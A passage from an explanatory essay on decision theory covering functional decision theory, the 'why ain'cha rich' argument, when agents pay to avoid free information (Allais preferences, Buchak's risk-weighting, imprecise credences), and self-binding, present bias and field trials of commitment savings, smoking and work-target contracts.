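William MacAskill devised a harsher example, which the forum post adapts. The last person in the universe must take one of two transparent boxes. The right-hand box holds a glitter bomb that will take hours to clean up, and the left-hand box holds a real bomb that will burn her to death if she takes that box. A predictor, now long dead, put the real bomb there only if he predicted that she would see it and take the right-hand box. He erred only once in a trillion trillion cases.

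Under functional decision theory, she should take the left-hand box and burn to death. A policy of taking the left-hand box carries a one in 10²⁴ chance of death, while a policy of taking the right-hand box guarantees hours of cleaning. The left-hand policy is therefore better unless burning to death is more than 10²⁴ times as bad as the cleaning. But she can see the bomb, and no future predictor will reward her for keeping to the policy. According to the post, MacAskill considers the example decisive against functional decision theory.

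The post's author suggests that people should commit themselves, as early as possible, to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to, and no longer treats policy choice as a rival account of rational decision. On this view, the person with the bomb does something locally irrational because she has bound herself psychologically. This makes her behaviour easier to understand, but it gives up the original aim, since the agent now has to bind herself successfully after all. The author admits that whether a person could keep such a commitment with her life at stake is an empirical question.

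Schwarz doubts that a general commitment of this kind would even be profitable. In his "Newcomb's Revenge", a demon works out what the agent would do in Newcomb's problem. The demon leaves the closed box empty if the agent would take one box in that problem, and puts $1,000,000 in it if the agent would take both. Everyone who faces the demon takes both boxes. People committed to taking one box in Newcomb's problem get $1,000, and the others get $1,001,000.

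Suppose the agent will meet either the original predictor or this demon, and both are nearly perfect. Committing to one-box gains the agent $999,000 with the predictor and loses it $1,000,000 with the demon, so the commitment raises its expected payoff only if the chance of meeting the predictor is more than about 50.03 per cent. A reader of Schwarz's post replied that people often reward those they judge trustworthy, while such demons are rare. Schwarz answered that ordinary people already care about integrity, reputation and one another, so everyday cooperation may not have the structure of Newcomb's problem. If the reader is right, the case for the commitment depends on what kinds of people the agent is likely to meet, and it needs credences about them before it has met any.

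Another question is which credences the agent should use to select its policy. It will pay the mugger if it chooses before the coin toss, but not if it chooses after seeing tails. Meacham considers using the agent's first credences but finds this arbitrary, and prefers the credences it ought to have had with no evidence. Those are hard to specify, and a policy chosen with so little knowledge may serve the agent badly once it knows more.

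### "Why ain'cha rich?"

People who take one box in Newcomb's problem usually leave with $1,000,000, and people who take two usually leave with $1,000. Evidential and causal decision theorists both expect this, and evidential theorists have long challenged causal theorists to explain why they end up poorer if their choice is rational.

Causal decision theorists usually reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. Wells explains this with a problem called Bluecomb, in which an observer puts $1,000,000 in the closed box if she judges that the agent has blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box each month and usually gets $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both boxes and usually gets $1,000. Blue is richer, but he leaves $1,000 behind every time, while Green could never have done better than she did. Wells argues that Newcomb's problem is similar. If the predictor relies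 on a brain scan, one-boxers get rich because they tend to have the brain property that the predictor rewards.

The comparison is imperfect because agents know their own eye colour. Once Blue knows his, taking one box gives him no new evidence about what is in it, so an evidential theorist would also advise him to take both. An agent in Newcomb's problem usually doesn't know the result of the scan, and its choice is evidence about that result. If the agent can bind itself before the scan, it can also change the result, and a causal theorist agrees that it should.

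Meacham finds the standard reply unsatisfying for another reason. It shows that causal theorists can consistently explain why evidential agents are richer, which is unsurprising and won't persuade an evidential theorist, who thinks that an act which reliably comes with a fortune is the rational one. A better reply would show that the argument from riches also counts against evidential theorists. The case with transparent boxes does this to some extent, since evidential agents end up poor there too.

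Frank Arntzenius described a case in which evidential agents do worse than causal agents. The Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win or lose that bet. An evidential agent always bets on the Red Sox, because it would rather win $2 than $1 if it hears "win" and would rather lose $1 than $2 if it hears "lose". It expects to lose $7 over the series. A causal agent ignores the predictor, always bets on the Yankees and expects to gain $7. Without the predictions, the evidential agent would also bet on the Yankees, so it should pay up to $14 to avoid hearing them.

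Wells thinks this argument has a subtle flaw and replaces it with one in which the predictor can't favour anyone. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or, absurdly, buy it for $3,000. Only after the coin has settled the contents does a predictor forecast whether the agent will buy. She then sets a light as follows:

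| Prediction | Cheque in the box | Invoice in the box |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes it for free | Light on | On or off at random |
| Agent buys it | On or off at random | Light off |

The agent can look at the light for free, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. If the predictor is perfect, an evidential agent that looks will buy the box whether the light is on or off. Suppose the light is on. If the agent buys the box, the box must contain the cheque, and the agent gains $3,000. If it takes the box for free, the chance of the cheque is 2/3, and its expected gain is about $2,667. If the light is off, buying the box gives an expected loss of about $3,667, which is better than the certain loss of $4,000 from taking it for free.

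Before looking, the agent knows that it would lose $2,000 on average by buying the box and gain $1,000 on average by taking it for free. It therefore pays the $2,000 fee and takes the box for free, for an average net loss of $1,000. It would have paid a fee of up to $3,000. A causal agent looks at the light, takes the box for free whatever it sees, and gains $1,000 on average.

In Viewcomb, looking was evidence about what was in the box. Here it is not, but once the agent knows whether the light is on, its choice becomes evidence about the contents, and the agent uses that evidence. Good's proof allows the agent's credences to depend on the result of the test, but not also on which act it is about to choose.

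An evidential agent that could bind itself to take the box for free after looking would avoid the fee, so a defender might say that it ends up poorer because it can't bind itself. Wells answers that causal agents who can't bind themselves either still do better, so this inability can't explain the difference. Meacham, writing before Wells, had concluded from the earlier cases that we should either ignore the argument from riches or be unhappy with both theories. Wells's case supports causal theory over evidential theory more strongly than those cases do, but it gives causal theory no advantage over policy choice. An agent with the policy "look, and take the box for free" also gains $1,000 on average, and no policy can do better, because a fair coin has already settled the contents and buying the box only costs money.

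## Do agents that do not maximise expected utility avoid information more readily?

Causal and evidential theorists disagree about how to calculate an act's expected utility, but both think the agent should maximise it. Good's proof assumes that the agent does so and has a single credence in each proposition. An agent that violates either assumption may pay to avoid free information even when its utilities are fixed, its evidence is accurate, nobody predicts the agent or reacts to it, and it has no doubts about its own reasoning.

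### The Allais gambles

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which most people depart from expected utility theory. Ahmed and Salow use a version with a lottery of 100 tickets. The agent holds a random ticket and chooses between A and B. On another occasion, with a new ticket, it chooses between C and D.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
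| A | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| D | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Most people prefer A to B, because A's prize is five times as large and only slightly less likely. But they prefer D to C, because D makes them certain of $1 million. No utility function for money fits both preferences. For an expected-utility agent, tickets 12 to 100 can't affect either comparison, since A and B pay the same on them, and so do C and D. On tickets 1 to 11, A is identical to C and B is identical to D, so an agent that prefers A to B must also prefer C to D.

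Suppose an agent with the usual preferences can find out whether its ticket is above 11 before it chooses between C and D. If the ticket is above 11, the choice makes no difference. Otherwise, the agent must choose between a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million and a certain $1 million. If it would then take the chance, accepting the information amounts to choosing C, although the agent now prefers D. A sophisticated agent will therefore pay a bookmaker $1 to let it choose D before learning anything.

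An agent that would take the certain $1 million has the same problem with the other pair, because the information would lead it to choose B when it now prefers A. So anyone with the usual preferences will pay to avoid the information in one choice or the other, even though the information costs nothing and the agent could learn whether its ticket is above 11 and still take the gamble it now prefers.

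Ahmed and Salow explain the failure by extending their comparison with tax policy. Suppose the people who correspond to tickets 1 to 11 all live in Alabama and everyone else lives in Wyoming. A government that values equality may prefer D for the country as a whole, because D gives everybody the same income. If it chooses the best regime for each state separately, it may pick C for Alabama, because it no longer considers inequality between the states. In the same way, an agent that dislikes variation across the whole lottery can't find its best plan by choosing the best act for each piece of news.

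### Buchak's defence of these preferences

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that such an agent can be rational. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, explain her theory by first rewriting expected utility. If an act's possible utilities, from worst to best, are u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, its expected utility is u₁ plus each further improvement multiplied by the probability of getting at least that improvement. Buchak applies a function r to those probabilities:

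u₁ + r(P(at least u₂)) × (u₂ − u₁) + … + r(P(uₙ)) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², uncertain improvements get less weight than their probability, so the worst case matters more. An agent that values every dollar equally will then value a coin toss for $10 or nothing at $2.50 instead of $5. The difference comes from r, which represents the agent's attitude to how a gamble spreads its good and bad outcomes, separately from its utilities.

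Suppose the prizes are $1,000 and $2,000 instead of $1 million and $5 million. With r(p) = p², D is worth $1,000 and C is worth 0.99² × $1,000 + 0.1² × $1,000 = $990.10, so the agent prefers D. A is worth $20 and B $12.10, so it prefers A to B. But if the agent learns that its ticket is 11 or below, C is worth (10/11)² × $2,000, or about $1,653, and the agent prefers it to D's certain $1,000. Before learning this, the agent values C at $9.90 less than D, so it should pay up to $9.90 to choose between them without the information. An expected-utility agent with the same utilities would choose C with or without the information, so it would be indifferent to it.

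Buchak's explanation is that evidence can be misleading. If the agent holds ticket 1, the true report "11 or below" leads it to give up $1,000 for nothing. If it holds one of tickets 2 to 11, it gains $1,000 from the same report. The possible benefits of free evidence always outweigh the danger of being misled for an expected-utility agent, but they may not for an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

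The effect also appears in the venture. The table compares what the free test is worth to an expected-utility agent and to an agent with r(p) = p²:

| Accuracy of the test | Value to the expected-utility agent | Value to the risk-weighted agent |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 1.60 |
| 90% | 3.12 | 0.36 |
| 80% | 2.24 | −0.78 |
| 70% | 1.36 | 0 |

With the 80 per cent test, investing only on a favourable result gives a 0.12 chance of losing 8, a 0.56 chance of 0 and a 0.32 chance of gaining 10. The risk-weighted agent values this at −8 + 0.88² × 8 + 0.32² × 10 = −0.78, so before the test it would prefer to decline whatever the result. But after a favourable result, the agent will value investing at 1.52 and will invest. It should therefore pay up to 0.78 not to run the test. The 70 per cent test does no harm, because the agent would decline after either result, and the 90 per cent test is accurate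 enough that the agent would want it. Campbell-Moore and Salow report that Buchak found the same pattern, in which the harmful evidence is informative enough to change the agent's choice but not too decisive.

If the agent has to run the 80 per cent test, it gains 0.78 by binding itself never to invest. The expected-utility agent lost 2.24 by making the same commitment. The earlier argument against binding assumed that a plan's value is a sum of separate parts, one for each test result, but risk-weighted value can't be split this way. Before the test, the 0.32 chance of gaining 10 has a weight of only 0.10. After a favourable result, the chance is 0.73 and its weight is 0.53. The agent's utilities and attitude to risk haven't changed, but it no longer prefers the plan it preferred before the test.

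Buchak's theory is attractive partly because expected utility theory has odd consequences of its own. Ahmed and Salow cite a result by the economist Matthew Rabin about people who value each extra dollar less as they get richer. If such a person always refuses an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100, expected utility theory implies that she should also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large.

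Other philosophers think that risk-weighting is the wrong remedy. Bottomley and Williamson (2024), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, agree that expected utility theory is too restrictive, but object that Buchak's theory violates Betweenness, the condition that an agent indifferent between two options should also be indifferent to letting chance choose between them. The agent with r(p) = p² values a certain $2.50 and a coin toss for $10 equally. If a second coin decides which of the two it gets, the combined gamble is worth only about $1.88 to the agent, so it would pay up to 62 cents to stop the second toss. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, rejects arguments by Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs that only expected-utility maximisers are rational. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, offers broader versions of Buchak's theory.

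### Many credences instead of one

An agent may also have too little evidence to settle on a single credence. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, represent such an agent by a set of probability functions. When the agent learns something, it conditionalises each function separately.

Suppose someone has tossed a fair coin and hidden the result. The agent knows nothing about the colour of a marble in a sealed box, so its probabilities that the marble is black range from 0 to 1. The coin toss and the marble's colour are unrelated. The agent can pay 40 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. All the agent's probability functions give heads a probability of 1/2, so the bet has an expected profit of 10 cents.

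A friend has seen both the coin and the marble. He offers to say whether they "match", meaning that the coin landed heads and the marble is black, or the coin landed tails and the marble is some other colour. If the probability of black is x, the probability of heads and black is x/2, and the probability of a match is x/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1/2. The probability of heads is therefore x given a match and 1 − x given a mismatch. Since x can be anything from 0 to 1, either report turns the agent's precise probability for heads into the whole range from 0 to 1. Decision theorists call this widening dilation.

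Under one decision rule, gamma-maximin, the agent chooses the act whose worst expected utility is highest. After either report, the worst expected value of the bet is −40 cents, so the agent declines and gets 0. If it doesn't listen, it takes the bet, which is worth 10 cents. It should therefore pay up to 10 cents not to hear the report. The information counts as free, since the agent could listen and then bet anyway.

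The same agent has reason to bind itself. Before it hears the report, its best plan is to take the bet regardless of what the friend says, which is worth 10 cents under every probability in its set. Betting only after a match could be worth as little as −20 cents. But the agent knows that it will decline the bet after either report, so if it can't avoid hearing one, it should pay up to 10 cents to commit itself to betting.

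Bradley and Steele compare the set of probabilities to a committee whose members each have a single credence. A member who is 90 per cent confident that the marble is black would bet after a match and decline after a mismatch, so listening would be worth 25 cents to her if she were in charge. A member who is 10 per cent confident would do the opposite and also value listening at 25 cents. Good's theorem applies to each member separately, so each would be glad to listen if she could make the later choice alone. But the committee will make that choice by gamma-maximin, and every member can foresee that it will decline the bet.

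### Keeping to a plan without being bound

These agents pay because they are sophisticated, and because they assume they will later choose whatever then seems best. The philosopher Edward McClennen denied that a rational agent has to choose in this way. On his view, it can be resolute and keep to the plan that was best at the outset. With the smaller prizes and a fee of $1 for avoiding the information, three agents with the same risk-weighted preferences would do as follows:

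| Agent | What it does | Value judged beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Accepts the information, intending to take D, then takes C if its ticket is 11 or below | $990.10 |
| Sophisticated | Pays $1 to choose first, and takes D | $999 |
| Resolute | Accepts the information and takes D anyway | $1,000 |

Free information can't harm the resolute agent, because it can plan to ignore what it learns. Campbell-Moore and Salow call this a somewhat trivial way to vindicate Good's conclusion. Ahmed and Salow's principle of Conditionality holds for a similar reason. Information can still be useful to a resolute agent, which in the venture would ignore the 80 per cent test but act on the 90 per cent one.

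It is hard to explain why the agent should stick to its plan. After a favourable result from the 80 per cent test, investing seems worth 1.52, but the resolute agent declines because of how the venture looked when other results were still possible. A sophisticated agent would ask why those possibilities should matter now that it knows they didn't happen. McClennen answers that an agent that reasons this way ends up worse off by its own standards. That gives it a good reason to want to be resolute, but an agent that doubts it will be resolute should still pay the $1. According to Ahmed and Salow, Buchak is open to resolute choice without being committed to it.

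### From free information to expected utility

The consequences of violating Independence might be an argument for expected utility theory. Campbell-Moore and Salow cite Peter Wakker's 1988 proof that every theory that allows violations of Independence sometimes gives a sophisticated agent reason to refuse free information. If rational agents never pay to avoid such information, they must satisfy Independence. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld's remark about free data seems to support a stronger conclusion, since the only theory they knew of that never permits such payments also requires a single prior.

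One version of the argument is that the Allais agent wastes money, because it pays $1 for D when it could have had D for free. Ahmed and Salow collect several replies. Real bookmakers don't know people's preferences well enough to charge for withholding information, and an agent could avoid one who did. D was also never really available for free, since the agent would have taken C after learning that its ticket was 11 or below. Finally, some philosophers judge only whether the agent is rational at each moment. Two rational prisoners can each defect and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated, and perhaps the same can happen with the agent's earlier and later selves.

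The reply about bookmakers is the weakest, because information often arrives without a bookmaker, as when a forecast comes on the radio and the agent has to get up to switch it off. The reply about availability is stronger, but it still means that the agent has to pay to get around its own future choice, which is what the critic found strange.

A second version of the argument derives Independence, without mentioning exploitation, from the premise that agents obviously ought to accept free information. Ahmed and Salow, drawing on Buchak, reply that this assumes what it should prove, because defenders of risk-avoidance dispute that the benefits of evidence always outweigh the risk of being misled.

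The charge seems fair, but it shows only that refusing the information can't serve as neutral evidence against Buchak, not that the refusal is reasonable. The premise is also too strong, because it would count against Ann, whom Neth describes as maximising expected utility but doubting how she will update. Campbell-Moore and Salow therefore restrict it to ideal cases, in which the evidence costs nothing, may be relevant, and is certain to be processed rationally. This excludes Ann, who fears that she will make a mistake, but not the Allais agent, which pays to avoid a later choice that is rational by its own theory. That is a drawback of the theory, but evidential decision theory has it too, as Viewcomb showed, so it isn't peculiar to theories that reject Independence.

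Buchak has another explanation of why refusing evidence seems wrong. Refusing it may serve the agent's goals but still be a failure of inquiry, since someone who wants accurate beliefs ought to look. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that this defence fails if the agent is also risk-avoidant in its pursuit of accuracy. Suppose its credence in a proposition is 0.65, and evidence would move it to 0.7 or 0.6 with equal probability. They measure accuracy with a score designed so that an agent with r(p) = p² regards its present credence as better than any other single number. On that score, where higher is better, keeping 0.65 is worth −0.455 and gathering the evidence is worth −0.470. They prove that, under some general conditions on the accuracy measure, similar cases exist for every smooth r that gives uncertain improvements less weight than their probability. They leave open whether to give up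 this kind of risk-avoidance or to accept that avoiding evidence can be good intellectual practice. *Risk Aversion and Elite-Group Ignorance* questions, on similar grounds, the practical assumption that people who hear accurate information about inequality between social groups will accept it.

Bradley and Steele find each of three claims plausible, though the claims can't all be true: paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, imprecise credences are permissible, and every plausible decision rule for agents with imprecise credences sometimes allows them to pay to avoid free evidence. They propose weakening the first claim, so that rationality may sometimes permit an agent to pay but must never require it.

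Gamma-maximin fails this standard, but a more permissive rule meets it. That rule excludes an act only if some other act is better on every probability in the agent's set, so the agent may bet or decline after either of the friend's reports. Bradley and Steele prove that listening is always permissible under this rule. Any act that a committee member thinks best after a report is permitted, so in her view listening might turn out at least as well as not listening.

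However, the rule permits a payment three times as large as any that gamma-maximin would require. A committee member who is certain that the marble is black values the bet at 60 cents after a match and −40 cents after a mismatch. Listening is worth between −20 and 30 cents to her, depending on when the agent bets. Paying 30 cents not to listen and then taking the 10-cent bet is worth −20 cents, which is no worse than the bottom of that range, so the rule permits this payment. Bradley and Steele still think this rule is better, because an agent that follows it can always choose to listen.

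## Why do people bind themselves, and does it help them?

The agents in the previous section would bind themselves because of how they treat risk and uncertainty. People usually say they do it because they expect to be tempted.

Ulysses is the standard example of self-binding. Circe warned him that the Sirens' song lures sailors to shipwreck, but he wanted to hear it, so he told his crew to block their ears and tie him to the mast. According to Surf Wiki's *Precommitment*, the social theorist Jon Elster made this the model case in a 1979 book. In Elster's view, people are rational enough to make plans but too weak-willed to be sure of keeping them, so they have to achieve rationality indirectly. One of his everyday examples is a smoker who tells her friends that she is giving up, so that she will lose some of their respect if she relapses.

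Suppose that before he sails, Ulysses assigns a utility of 10 to hearing the song and getting home, 6 to getting home without hearing it, and −100 to dying on the rocks. Without the ropes, he would have to block his own ears too and get only 6, so the ropes are worth 4 to him.

The Sirens' song may change what Ulysses wants, so that while it lasts he would rather join them than get home. Or it may leave his preferences unchanged but take away his control over his actions, so that he would steer for the rocks while still ranking death last. In Homer's story he signals to the crew to untie him, which suggests that his preferences have changed, although if the song can take away his control over his steering, it could also take away his control over his gestures.

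In both cases, the man at the mast differs from the maximiser who gave the orders, because he either has different utilities or doesn't act on the ones he has. The argument that a lone agent gains nothing by binding itself assumes that neither change occurs.

The difference does matter to whoever has to enforce the binding. The crew who keep Ulysses tied up are doing what he still wants if he has only lost control, but if his wants have changed, they are overruling him for the sake of what he wanted earlier. People who sign a "Ulysses contract" ask others to overrule them, for example by treating them during a future episode of mental illness even if they refuse at the time. Andreou calls such contracts particularly controversial, but thinks they are also of interest in more ordinary cases of temptation.

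### Present bias in numbers

Present bias changes a person's preferences in a regular way, without an outside influence like the Sirens' song. Suppose doing a task lowers a person's utility by 6 tomorrow and raises it by 10 the day after. The table shows how three people value the task today and again tomorrow, when the work is due.

| Person | Judged today | Judged tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Counts every day equally | −6 + 10 = +4 | −6 + 10 = +4 |
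| Counts everything after the present at half | −3 + 5 = +2 | −6 + 5 = −1 |
| Halves the value again for each day of delay | −3 + 2.5 = −0.5 | −6 + 5 = −1 |

The person in the second row has present bias. Today she wants to do the task, but tomorrow she won't do it. She should pay up to 2 today to be bound if she foresees this, but she will pay nothing if she doesn't, because she expects to do the task anyway.

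The person in the third row is even less patient, but he has no use for binding because he doesn't want to do the task today and won't want to tomorrow. Discounting at a constant rate, however steep, never reverses a person's preference between two dates as they approach. Present-biased people change their minds because they discount more between today and tomorrow than between tomorrow and the day after.

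Economists call the factor of one half β. A person can also be partly aware of her bias, and whether she wants to bind herself then depends on what she expects her β to be. She will want to do the task tomorrow if her β is above 0.6, since 0.6 × 10 = 6. If her β is really 0.5 but she believes it will be 0.7, she knows she has a bias but still expects to do the task, so she sees no need for a commitment.

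When a person can choose how hard to work, present bias makes her do less work rather than none. In a lecture example from Laibson (2018), effort e reduces utility by ½e² now and adds e later. The best amount of effort is 1, but a person with present bias will choose β. If β is one half, she does half the work she had planned but still gets three-quarters of the net benefit, because the effort she skips is the most tiring. So a large change in behaviour may do her fairly little harm. Laibson's example of a commitment is a promise to give each of three co-authors $1,000 if he fails to finish a draft by Friday night.

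Andreou compares a person's selves on different days to players in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a task comes up every day for ten days, starting today. To today's self, doing the task today is worth −1, and doing it on any one of the other nine days is worth +2. Today's self would most like to skip it today and do it on the other nine days, but each later self will also want to skip its own day. If the person could bind herself only by starting today, she should still do so, because doing the task on all ten days is worth −1 + 9 × 2 = 17 to today's self.

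Making a commitment can take effort, and people may put that off too. Andreou calls this second-order procrastination. Suppose the person needs 6 units of effort to set up a commitment that covers the task from the next day onwards. If she sets it up today, it covers nine tasks and is worth 18 − 6 = 12. If she sets it up tomorrow, it covers only eight, but the delayed effort counts half as much, so it seems worth 16 − 3 = 13. She therefore puts it off, and tomorrow she is likely to put it off again. So a person who never gets round to binding herself may still sincerely want to.

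### When resisting is the cost

In 2001 the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed a different account, in which a person with stable preferences may want a smaller menu because resisting temptation is unpleasant. Each item has an ordinary value u and a temptation value v. The value of a menu is

max (u + v) − max v,

where both maximums are taken over the items on the menu. The person chooses the item with the highest sum of the two values, and the amount subtracted is the strongest temptation she faces.

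Suppose a salad has an ordinary value of 10 and doesn't tempt the diner, while a burger has an ordinary value of 4 and a temptation value of 5.

| Menu | What she orders | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|
| Salad only | Salad | 10 + 0 − 0 = 10 |
| Burger only | Burger | 4 + 5 − 5 = 4 |
| Both | Salad | 10 + 0 − 5 = 5 |

She orders the salad even when the burger is available, but resisting the burger lowers her utility by 5, so she would pay up to 5 to eat somewhere that doesn't serve it. If the burger's temptation value were 7, she would give in, because 4 + 7 is more than 10. The menu with both dishes would then be worth 4, the same as a menu with only the burger.

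The proof that removing options can't help a standard agent doesn't apply to the diner, because having the burger on the menu makes her worse off even if she orders what she would have ordered without it.

Gul and Pesendorfer's theory lets the payoff from a salad depend on what else is on the menu, but it still rules out some preferences. The value of a combined menu always lies between the values of the two menus that make it up, so nobody in the model prefers the combined menu to both shorter ones. This excludes a diner who wants two dishes available because she doesn't yet know which she will feel like eating.

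The two accounts differ about people who would resist temptation anyway. A present-biased person gains nothing by removing an option she knows she won't choose, whereas the diner gains 5. The accounts are hard to tell apart by observing who accepts a commitment, because some people would accept under either one.

### Locked savings, cigarettes and typing

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested that prediction with a rural bank in the Philippines. They surveyed 1,777 current and former clients and offered 710 of them, chosen at random, an account that they couldn't withdraw from until they reached a date or balance they chose. The account paid the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary one, so the restriction brought no financial reward. Of the 710 clients, 202 (28 per cent) opened an account.

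After a year, average savings had risen by 411 pesos more in the group assigned to the offer than in the control group. The difference was only about $8, or 81 per cent of the clients' earlier balances. In the survey, clients had also chosen between imaginary payments at different dates. Women whose choices showed more impatience about the near future than the distant future were more likely to open an account. The pattern for men was similar but not statistically significant.

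This result supports the idea that some people know about their self-control problems and act on that knowledge. Ashraf and colleagues note that it fits both present bias and Gul and Pesendorfer's model. Besides having their money locked away, clients wrote down a savings goal, most often a celebration such as Christmas or a birthday, and 167 of them paid a small fee for a money box that only the bank could open. The box was easy to break, so any help it gave was mostly psychological.

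Some clients may also have wanted to keep the money from other people. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines* reports that married women with little bargaining power spent 1,457 pesos more on goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances when offered an account of their own. A wife who locks up her savings to keep her husband from spending them may have no problem with self-control.

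A commitment to stop smoking is harder to explain this way. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, worked with the same bank, whose staff approached smokers in the street. A smoker who signed up deposited money for six months and then took a urine test. If he passed, he got his money back without interest, and if he failed, the bank gave it to charity. Only 11 per cent of the smokers who received the offer accepted it, and they deposited an average of 550 pesos, about a fifth of a month's income.

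Smokers who were offered the contract were 3 percentage points more likely than the control group to pass the test at six months. In a surprise test at twelve months, when no money was at stake, they were 3.4 to 5.7 points more likely to pass, depending on what one assumes about the people who didn't take it. The control group's rate was between 9 and 15 per cent, so the effect is substantial for a contract that so few people signed.

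However, 66 per cent of those who signed failed the six-month test, so less than 4 per cent of everyone who received the offer both signed and passed. The highest estimate of the offer's effect at twelve months, 5.7 percentage points, could therefore be right only if the offer also helped some people who had failed the earlier test or never signed. Giné and colleagues suggest that the smokers who failed may have overrated their self-control, or may have known their chances and wanted to make a serious attempt. Those who failed had also deposited less than the others, which limited their losses. A bank employee visited most clients every week to collect deposits, so some may have stopped smoking partly to avoid embarrassment and not only to keep their money.

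In *Self-Control at Work*, Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015) studied commitment among people who made the same choice many times. For 13 months they observed data-entry workers in India, 102 employees according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Commitment Contracts on Workplace Productivity in India*. The workers earned a fixed rate for each field they entered accurately. On randomly chosen days they could set themselves a target, and they earned only half the usual rate if they missed it. A target could therefore lower a worker's pay for a given amount of output but never raise it.

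Workers nevertheless chose a target 36 per cent of the time. Doing so raised their output by about 6 per cent, as much as an 18 per cent increase in the rate of pay would have. Other results also suggest that self-control was the reason. The researchers assigned workers' weekly paydays at random, and workers produced 8 per cent more on paydays than at the start of the pay week. Steady discounting could explain this only at a rate of 4 per cent a day, which would make a dollar due in a year worth less than a ten-thousandth of a cent today. Workers whose output rose more than average towards payday were also 13.8 percentage points more likely to choose targets, according to J-PAL, and the difference grew as they gained experience.

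One finding didn't fit the idea that the wish to work hard fades as the work gets closer. If it does, workers should choose targets more often the evening before than on the morning itself, but they chose them about equally often. Kaur and colleagues suggest that workers waited until morning to learn about commute delays or a slow network. When there was little uncertainty of this kind, workers did choose targets more often the evening before. This explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it only after seeing the results.

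Of these three trials, the one with the workers gives the best evidence that people bind themselves because of present bias. It links the demand for targets to a pattern in the same workers' behaviour, and the workers had months to find out whether targets suited them.

### Commitments that are too weak

Nearly accurate self-knowledge can do more harm than none. Suppose the person in the first table, whose β is 0.5, believes it will be 0.55. She expects tomorrow's task to look worth −6 + 5.5 = −0.5, so she signs a contract to pay 0.6 immediately if she doesn't do it. But the task will really look worth −1, so she will prefer to pay the 0.6 and miss the reward. If she had believed her β would be 0.7, she would have signed nothing and kept the 0.6.

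John, in *When Commitment Fails*, argues that people often choose commitment contracts that harm them. In a trial with 913 people in the Philippines, John offered some of them a savings plan with regular instalments and let them choose the plan and the penalty for abandoning it. The offer raised average bank savings considerably, but 55 per cent of those who accepted defaulted and lost money. People who seemed to understand their own present bias well were less likely to sign up and less likely to default. John concludes that many of the others knew about their present bias but underestimated it, and so chose penalties too small to change their behaviour.

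People can also default because of lost income or other bad luck, so a default doesn't prove that the penalty was too weak. A simpler account, which restricts withdrawals but has no penalty for missed deposits, may suit people better when their income is unpredictable. Innovations for Poverty Action's *When Commitment Fails* reports that 42 per cent of people offered this kind of account accepted it, compared with 27 per cent for the instalment plan.

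### Why don't more people do it?

If present bias is common, businesses should be able to make money by selling commitments. Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, finds very little selling of commitments outside projects run by behavioural economists and their students. Even stickK, a company that arranges commitment contracts online, was the idea of two economists and a business student. One of the economists, Dean Karlan, worked on both the savings and the smoking trials. In most experiments only a minority of people accept a commitment, and few will pay much for one.

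Laibson explains this with a model of a single task that a person can do on any day. The effort it takes varies from day to day, and she learns each day's cost only that morning. Every day that she leaves the task undone costs her a further amount. In his main example the effort costs anything from $0 to $40, with an average of $20, and her β is 0.7. She can commit herself in advance to doing the task on the first day, whatever the effort turns out to be, or leave herself free to wait for an easier day. Her expected total cost depends on how expensive delay is:

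| Cost of each day's delay | Free to choose, no bias | Free to choose, β of 0.7 | Committed to the first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $15.00 | $15.97 | $20 |
| $20 | $20.00 | $21.93 | $20 |
| $40 | $20.00 | $20.00 | $20 |

When delay costs $5 a day, the person waits longer than she should, but this costs her only 97 cents on average. A commitment would cost her about $4, because she could no longer avoid doing the task on a day when it is especially hard. When delay costs $40 a day, she does the task on the first day anyway. A commitment helps her only when the cost of delay is between these two, and then only slightly. At $20 a day it is worth $1.93 to her, so she would not pay a fee of $5, Laibson's rough estimate of the cost and trouble of setting up a contract.

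Someone who underestimates her bias sees even less reason to commit. If she thinks her β will be 0.85, the commitment worth $1.93 seems worth only 46 cents. Laibson concludes that present bias creates demand for commitment only in special cases, though people may accept commitments that are free or nearly free.

Laibson's example concerns a single task with modest stakes, and a smoker or heavy drinker may lose far more by giving in. He also counts only "pure" commitments, which restrict a person's choices and bring no other benefit. Ashraf and colleagues mention several popular arrangements that restrict people but also benefit them in other ways, such as mortgages, workplace pensions and savings clubs. In the early twentieth century, many Americans joined Christmas clubs, which committed them to a schedule of deposits and limited their withdrawals.

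People may even end up bound without seeing a need for it. *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) describes people who choose organisations simply because past members have done well there. If those members did well because the organisation restricted them, a newcomer unaware of her own bias gets the restriction too. Kaur and colleagues point out that a worker's lapses in self-control also reduce her employer's profits, so fixed hours and minimum output may serve them both.

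### Agreeing to exercise more, and less

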